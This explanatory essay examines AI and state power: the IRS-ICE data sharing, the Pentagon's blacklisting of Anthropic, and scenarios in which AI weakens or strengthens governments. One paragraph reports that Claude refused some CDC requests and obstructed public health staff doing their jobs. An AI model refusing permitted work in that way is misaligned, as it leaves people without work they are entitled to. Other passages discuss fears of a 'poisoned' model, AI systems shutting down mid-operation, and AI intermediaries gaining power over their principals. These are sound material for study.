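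The IRS and ICE signed a data-sharing agreement in April 2025, and several IRS officials quit over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). ICE then sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people. The IRS returned addresses for 47,289 of them, fewer than 4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). It matched 90 percent of those by name and taxpayer number, without comparing addresses. Entries in ICE's file needed only a five- or nine-digit number where the zip code would go, and some read "Unknown Address." The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the IRS's responses.

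These figures count addresses, so they don't measure how many people ICE found by using them. The matching didn't need advanced AI, because a database query can compare names and numbers. The process saved labor by leaving out the official who was supposed to check each request. At ten minutes each, checking 1.28 million requests would take about 107 people working full time for a year.

In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the agreement was probably lawful. The statute allows the IRS to give out addresses in answer to a proper request, and the judges saw no limit on how many requests ICE could make. But a lower court had blocked the actual procedure in November 2025, and another panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld that order in September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without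 any individual review" (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). A court in Massachusetts had separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. The government appealed that order, with argument scheduled for October.

Together, the rulings leave a limit that depends on how many officers ICE has. ICE could have software fill in a real address for each person and attach an officer's name to each request, but that officer would still have to be working on the case. Divided among 22,000 officers, 1.28 million requests come to about 58 each, which is a heavy load but much less absurd than one employee receiving them all. Congress wrote the rule for an agency with few officers and paper files, and it protects less as the agency grows.

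The exchange may also cost the government money. Many immigrants without legal status have filed tax returns, partly because they trusted the IRS to keep them confidential. The government will find it harder to tax or locate those who now stop filing.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War by the administration) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to \$200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department knew about these limits when it cleared the company for classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross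 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses," and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. He argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the military fights, within the law. At a meeting on February 24, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said no supplier would have a veto over the department.

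Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. One example is software that can read millions of records an agency already holds. He also wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

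Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which treats the company as a danger, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, which treats it as indispensable.

Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defense. In early March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

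The civilian agencies quickly obeyed an order given in a social media post, without any AI to enforce it. The personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the agency that runs government purchasing suspended access the same day. An instruction at the State Department was "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." Truman had predicted a different response to Eisenhower, who he said would give orders and nothing would happen. But switching off a product is easy to order and check, unlike changing how thousands of officials judge benefit claims.

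### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws are heard in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

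The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned." Lin replied that the military tests each new version before using it and that any company's model carries the same uncertainty. She also cited a March 4 email, sent a day after the designation, in which the official who had written the case against Anthropic told the company they were "very close" to a deal. She stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

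The D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other law, sided with the government 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of an unpredictable technology. Lin had counted the same unpredictability against the government because it does not distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies.

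Lin's ruling stops agencies from enforcing Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the second designation standing, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

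### Whether a supplier can restrain the state

The two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the terms, so a department could break them unnoticed. A limit trained into the model doesn't need monitoring to take effect. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests and obstructed public health staff doing their jobs until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

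A supplier's refusal also does little to restrain the government if the supplier is easy to replace. Hegseth said that other companies had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But if a supplier is hard to replace, its refusal gives unelected executives real power over military policy, and Hegseth's objection to a veto becomes much stronger.

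In April 2026, while Anthropic's case went on, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The government evidently still wanted something that Anthropic's rivals didn't offer. But Anthropic told the court that the measures, if restored, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a risk few suppliers could take. CCIA, a technology trade group, criticizes the D.C. Circuit's reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying it could expose any contractor that argues with the Pentagon over terms.

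There is a good case that refusing to sell is legitimate in itself. A company that declines a contract leaves the government free to act by other means, and Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government without giving it any right to the government's business. But the same freedom would protect a company that refused to let its AI audit billionaires or inspect coal mines. Suppliers can restrain a government only in ways their owners choose, and the owners can change their minds, as Anthropic did about most of its restrictions.

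A statute against AI-assisted mass surveillance would bind every supplier and every agency, and voters could hold lawmakers responsible for it. No such statute exists yet, but the two camps in the debate about AI and the state agree on a smaller point, which is their support for Anthropic. Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting the company, as did the Foundation for American Innovation, which published Hammond's essays. Former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support.

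### What held the government back

Judges repeatedly tried to slow the job cuts. Two district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate dismissed probationary employees, and another paused mass layoffs, but higher courts suspended those orders. A later order paused the layoffs that began in October 2025. Congress then canceled those layoffs and banned new ones until January 30, 2026, in the law that ended a government shutdown. The later order and the law did restrain layoffs, but formal layoffs accounted for only 2 percent of departures in 2025. Neither judges nor Congress stopped agencies from offering people money to resign and leaving their jobs unfilled.

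The courts enforced the law on tax data, but the IRS had sent all 47,289 addresses before the first injunction. The officials who resigned didn't stop the transfer either. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the problem of late court rulings to get worse as software speeds up the government. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the administration on tax data and for it on Anthropic in the same month. The two panels had different judges and applied different laws. The tax statute lists the steps an agency must take, so a judge can check whether it took them, while the supply chain laws leave much more to the secretary's judgment.

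Members of Congress who objected to the sharing of tax data wrote letters, questioned the head of the IRS and introduced a resolution. In March 2026, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus also led 115 members in filing a brief to defend the injunction, the caucus's fourth brief on the subject. Congress as a whole had meanwhile funded ICE's expansion. The protection that held in court came from a law Congress passed in the 1970s.

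Besides their partial win over Medicaid records, states also limited deployments. In December 2025, Illinois persuaded the Supreme Court to keep blocking Trump's use of the National Guard around Chicago, where the administration said troops would protect immigration agents. In Minneapolis, federal agents killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during an immigration operation in January 2026. Weeks of large protests followed, and in February the administration announced that the operation was ending. Officials attributed this to better cooperation from local authorities, so the protests may not have been the only cause. ICE kept its officers, detention funding and databases after the agents left the city.

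The federal government therefore became less able to serve and regulate but more able to coerce, although the increase in coercive power was narrow. The Justice Department lost almost 9 percent of its staff, and the government has less power over wealthy people when it audits fewer partnerships. Most of the increase fell on immigrants, along with citizens whom agents mistook for immigrants or who got in the agents' way. AI explains little of either change so far. The staff cuts will also be harder to undo than the growth in enforcement. A later Congress could cancel whatever remains of ICE's money in a single bill, but an agency that has lost a quarter of its examiners, and the people who would have trained their successors, needs years to rebuild.

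## Which way AI could push a society out of the corridor

Samuel Hammond's original forecast and Alan Rozenshtein's point to opposite sides of the corridor. In a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Bullock, Hammond and their colleagues think a free society could leave on either side. They define AGI as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A government that used AGI to watch and control people could become a Despotic Leviathan. If individuals and private groups gained more from AGI than the government did, people might stop accepting the state's authority, and the country would drift toward an Absent Leviathan.

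### Cases, agencies and votes

Bullock and colleagues look for these dangers in individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways voters tell a government what to do.

US agencies have mostly used AI to gather and sort information for the officials who make decisions. With AGI, one program could read the licensing rules while others checked court rulings and requested missing data from third parties, leaving an official to approve or reject the result. Such a system could allow for circumstances that fixed rules ignore. But nobody can punish a program for breaking the law, and if several agencies use the same model, one flaw could lead all of them to harm people.

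In 2002, the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a shift from street-level bureaucracies, where officials meet the public, to system-level bureaucracies, where software decides and few officials deal with individual cases. For example, a police officer who pulls over a speeding driver can listen to her explanation and let her go with a warning, but a camera that reads her license plate and a program that mails the fine can't. So far, this shift has happened mainly where the rules leave little to judgment. AGI could extend it to harder questions, such as whether someone is too ill to work.

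An agency could run one large AGI system that copies itself to handle every case, or it could give separate AI agents the posts that officials hold now, each with its own duties and records. The single system would probably be faster, but Bullock and colleagues warn that a handful of people would control it unless its designers spread control more widely. Separate agents would preserve some internal checks, but these would be weak if every agent were a copy of the same model.

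Voters could use AI to give a government more detailed instructions than a ballot allows. Researchers have tested language models that predict people's policy views from short profiles, and a more accurate "digital twin" could someday vote for its owner on questions she has no time to study. A twin that agreed with her 99 percent of the time would still get one vote in a hundred wrong, perhaps on questions where she had changed her mind. Whoever trained the twins could also bias millions of votes slightly in one direction. Digital twins could therefore strengthen society's control over the state or help the state fake the public's consent.

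### The legibility arms race and the speed of adoption

Officials and software can act only on what the government knows, and AI can increase or reduce that knowledge. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" between the state and its citizens. A government can use AI to analyze camera footage and payments as they come in, while citizens can use it to disguise their finances, conceal their communications or invent identities. Even honest activity could become hard for the government to track if billions of AI agents were buying, selling and signing contracts for their users.

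Neither the state nor the people hiding information from it have the advantage everywhere, since wages are much harder to hide than cash income. Hiding and fraud can weaken the state, but they can also give it a reason to demand more information from everyone. If 900 of the 1,000 applications to a benefits office came from invented people, the office would have to check the identities of the 100 real applicants too. A compulsory digital ID would help the office, but it could also make those 100 people easier to track in the rest of their lives.

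Bullock and colleagues expect the state to lose authority if AGI spreads through society faster than through government, and they see despotism as the more likely danger if government adopts it faster.

This test is hard to apply because different parts of a government adopt AI at different speeds. Courts have adopted it more slowly than the people who use it to write lawsuits, while ICE officers have facial recognition on their phones and the people they stop have nothing comparable. The test also leaves out what each side can do with the technology. An excellent AI lawyer can help a citizen argue with an agency, but it doesn't give her the government's power to detain people.

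### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the state and society each start with a power of 10, and a country stays in the corridor as long as the state's power divided by society's is between 0.67 and 1.5. The table shows how different effects of AI could produce each outcome that writers predict.

| Case | State | Society | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain equally | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1.00 | Inside the corridor |
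| Private users adopt first | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0.60 | State too weak |
| A few people control the state's AI | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | 1.67 | State too strong |
| A weakened state clamps down | 12 × 2 = 24 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 2.40 | State too strong |
| The state stops needing citizens | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 1.67 | State too strong |

In the last row, the state becomes despotic without gaining any power, because society has lost so much. Timing also matters. Suppose both sides will eventually triple their power, but society doubles its power when the state has gained only 20 percent. The ratio falls to 0.60 before it can return to 1. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a side that falls far enough behind stops investing, so the state might never catch up.

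A society can also leave the corridor without the change showing up in a single measure of state power. Suppose a state's capacity to provide services and its capacity to coerce both start at 10. Budget cuts then reduce service capacity to 5, AI and extra officers raise coercive capacity to 20, and society's power grows to 12. The state's average capacity is 12.5, or 1.04 times society's power, which is well inside the corridor. But its service capacity is 0.42 times society's power, and its coercive capacity is 1.67 times. Citizens might wait years for a disability hearing and have no way to restrain the police. The US government moved in this direction in 2025 and 2026, though nobody has measured how far.

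The number for society's power has a similar problem, because AI that helps a trader hide his sales weakens the state without giving anyone more control over it.

### If private users adopt AI first

AI would push a society out of the corridor through state weakness only if the government remained slow to adapt. Hammond said in his interview with the Center for Humane Technology that it might, because companies that fail to adapt go out of business and others replace them, but there is only one federal government. Giving officials an AI assistant wouldn't be enough, because laws set many of the procedures that slow them down. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, couldn't abandon lengthy human trials even if a simulation became good enough to replace them.

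But rapid adoption by companies doesn't necessarily make society stronger. When Palantir builds software to help ICE choose whom to arrest, it adds to the state's power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme scenario, in which the US government protects the leading AI companies from spies because their models could help someone design weapons, and the companies gradually merge with the security agencies. The companies' lead over the civil service would then strengthen the state that society has to restrain. For private adoption to weaken the state, powerful AI also has to reach people who can defy the government or do without it.

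### If control is easy to centralize

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A dictator who depends on 200 generals, police chiefs and senior officials has to keep them loyal with money and favors, and any of them might change sides. If AI did most of their work, the dictator might need only the few engineers who maintained it. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who defend democracy in *Liberalism Forever*, have raised the possibility in discussing the essay that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracies more competitive. Rozenshtein's cognitive proxy also relies on the premise that whoever controls the AI controls everything it decides.

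Software is also easy to copy, which could spread power instead of concentrating it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that suggested advanced AI could be much cheaper than people had thought. Carvalho argues that if individuals could run AGI on their own computers, the leading companies could no longer coerce people by cutting off access. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will control AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government could use it to dominate its citizens. The government would still have police and prisons that dissidents lack, and it could restrict private use of AGI on security grounds while continuing to use it.

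The ruler might also control the AI less fully than this forecast assumes. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu 2026) compares AI systems to the officials who stood between Chinese emperors and their empire. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which gave them power over policy while his formal authority stayed the same. An AI system that summarized every report for a president would hold a similar position. But citizens would be no freer under a centralized state if its leader lost control of it.

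### Collapse followed by a clampdown

In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond warned that a weak state could become despotic. Once governments see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, he wrote, they will be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion." Drawing on Hobbes's argument for a strong state, he argues that when technology makes it easier for people to harm each other, they tend to end up with either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. His main example is the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, in which protesters organized online and several governments fell. China's leaders studied the revolts and expanded their surveillance of the internet.

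An armed group or a stronger country could replace the old government as ruler. Hammond points out that Afghanistan's weak state left people exposed to violence, which gave the Taliban a chance to provide order on its own terms. In his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he predicts that after 2040 countries will divide into police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with digital governments like Estonia's. In this forecast, the strong states then use AI to conquer their failed neighbors.

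This sequence requires somebody to keep or acquire enough force to end the disorder. In the table, the state's power has to rise from 0.6 times society's to more than 1.5 times. A government that can no longer collect taxes may be unable to gain that much power, because it can't pay its police for long. A weak state can also last for decades without anyone imposing order, as Lebanon's has.

A government could still clamp down before it collapsed, because its capacity to coerce can grow while its services decline, as happened in the United States. An early clampdown is therefore more plausible than a sudden recovery after collapse.

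Hammond's three-way split also suggests that AI won't push every country in the same direction. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) use the Black Death to show how one shock can have opposite effects. It killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people, which made surviving workers more valuable. Their new bargaining power helped weaken feudalism in Western Europe, but in the East, lords used their existing power to hold down wages, and serfdom grew stronger.

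Nagar and Eaves expect AI to drive countries further apart if it improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few of them. If it develops slowly and spreads widely, they expect governments to have time to copy what works elsewhere. They don't identify which institutions would send a country toward weakness or despotism, so their argument is more useful for doubting a single worldwide forecast than for predicting what will happen in a particular country.

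### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Society could also lose power without a collapse or a power grab. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the bureaucracy. States expanded schooling and political rights in part because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who may refuse orders to fire on a crowd. If AI and robots did all these jobs, the state would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

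Historical research gives this argument some support. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort, who argued that manufacturing jobs made mass protest more likely and more expensive to suppress, which favored democracy. Carvalho adds that European elites shared wealth and political power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened industrial production. Workers who have been replaced by robots can't threaten production by striking.

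Taxes work in a similar way. Suppose a state gets 80 percent of its revenue from ordinary people's wages and spending. If half of them refused to pay, it would lose 40 percent of its revenue. If they supplied 10 percent because most of the money came from AI companies, the same tax strike would cost the state 5 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI systems by the number of tokens (pieces of text) they process, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia, whose government has used oil money to buy its people's support. Norway is harder for the theory to explain, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

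Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to replace citizens' taxes with revenue from AI, which would make it rich and independent. Carvalho instead expects many governments to run short of money. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare, and countries outside the US would struggle to tax American AI companies that moved their profits to tax havens. The very rich could also stop buying things. If a family converted its car factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

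Which way a society leaves the corridor therefore depends partly on whether its government can tax AI. Governments that can may no longer need their citizens, while those that can't may become unable to provide services or dependent on the companies that still have money. *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Such a tax would prevent a budget crisis, but it would also make the state more like an oil monarchy unless voters kept control over how it spent the money.

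*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, objects that if AI does what people tell it to, the people who own companies and run governments will keep their power. Power would then likely become extremely concentrated in a few people, and everyone else would lose theirs. This is a serious objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it matters less for the corridor, because a society that can't restrain a small elite is already outside it.

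The notes also argue that a gradual problem gives people time to notice and respond. Citizens who can still vote can use their votes to tax AI, protect the right to protest and limit what the police automate. Retired people supply little labor and no soldiers, but they still have political influence, and their votes help to protect their pensions. However, they live among workers whom the state still needs, and votes achieve little if a government can ignore the result. Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for. The risk depends on how far the state would still respect elections once nobody could punish it for ignoring them.

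### Remedies that could open the other exit

Privacy technology makes despotism harder. Some methods let software analyze encrypted records without revealing them, so a benefits office could confirm that a claimant earned less than the legal limit without seeing her bank account. But a tool that hid everyone's bank accounts completely would also help people evade tax. Bullock and colleagues suggest letting officials bypass this protection in well-defined circumstances. How well that safeguard works depends on who approves each request. The law already limited when the IRS could share addresses, but the agency still sent tens of thousands of them to ICE.

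Human oversight lets people refuse bad orders, but thorough oversight takes a lot of staff time. If AI drafted 100,000 benefit decisions a year and an official spent an hour checking each one, the agency would need about 60 full-time reviewers. At one minute per check, it would need only one. An agency with a backlog will be tempted to choose the one-minute check, in which an official signs the decision but exercises very little judgment.

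Niu argues that signing off gives officials little control when software has already chosen the evidence and written the draft. Using data from several countries for 2016 to 2024, he found that places with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for growth in their AI industries. The data don't show whether these places had fewer failures or dealt with them out of public view. Niu recommends slowing the process at points where someone can check it. For example, an agency could have officials decide a random sample of cases from the original files before seeing the AI's draft. This would need far fewer staff than reviewing every case, but it would catch only some mistakes.

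Hammond puts more emphasis on helping the government keep up. He told the Center for Humane Technology that reform on the necessary scale would probably take something like the Department of Government Efficiency, which could ignore many of the usual political constraints, though he called its record mixed. Giving the president more freedom to reorganize the government in this way reduces the danger of a weak state but increases the danger of a despotic one.

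Estonia's "government-as-API," which Hammond discussed on Forethought's podcast, is a less forceful way to modernize. An API lets one program request data or a service from another. Estonian agencies keep separate databases and exchange information through a shared system called X-Road, which records the requests. Citizens use a digital ID to file taxes and sign documents, and for much of their data, they can see which agencies have looked at it.

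Such a system makes services cheap and quick, which helps keep a society from leaving the corridor because its state is too weak. It also makes it easier for the state to assemble a file on anyone. A record of requests would have shown immigrants that ICE had obtained their addresses, but it would not have stopped the transfer. Estonia's safeguards work only as long as courts and regulators can punish misuse, so a country that copied the software without those institutions could move toward despotism. A shared system can also fail all at once. In 2017, researchers found a security flaw affecting about 750,000 Estonian ID cards, and the government suspended the digital functions of cards their holders had not yet updated.

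AI for courts and legislatures could help keep a society from leaving the corridor on either side, because it would increase the state's capacity and strengthen the institutions that restrain the president. Hammond suggests that members of Congress use AI to find out what a bill would do in their states and whether it hides unwelcome provisions. In 2025, Congress considered a tax bill of more than 1,000 pages. Members often have only 24 or 48 hours to read such a bill, and reading 1,000 pages at two minutes each would take 33 hours. Hammond also thinks courts will need some form of AI judge to cope with a flood of lawsuits.

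These tools would do little to restrain the president if the executive branch supplied or controlled them. A court that relied on the Justice Department's model to summarize its cases would have the same problem as the Tang emperors. Congress could pay for separate models and employ its own experts to test them, but the companies that built them would gain some influence over the legislature. Better information also doesn't make legislators willing to act on it. Congress knew that ICE was expanding and voted to pay for more officers.

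Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and many countries choose juries, so that a small elite connected to the AI industry would find it harder to control the whole legislature. Ordinary citizens would then have a direct say in lawmaking even if the economy no longer needed their work. But members chosen this way would have little experience of lawmaking and would probably rely more than career politicians do on AI to explain bills.
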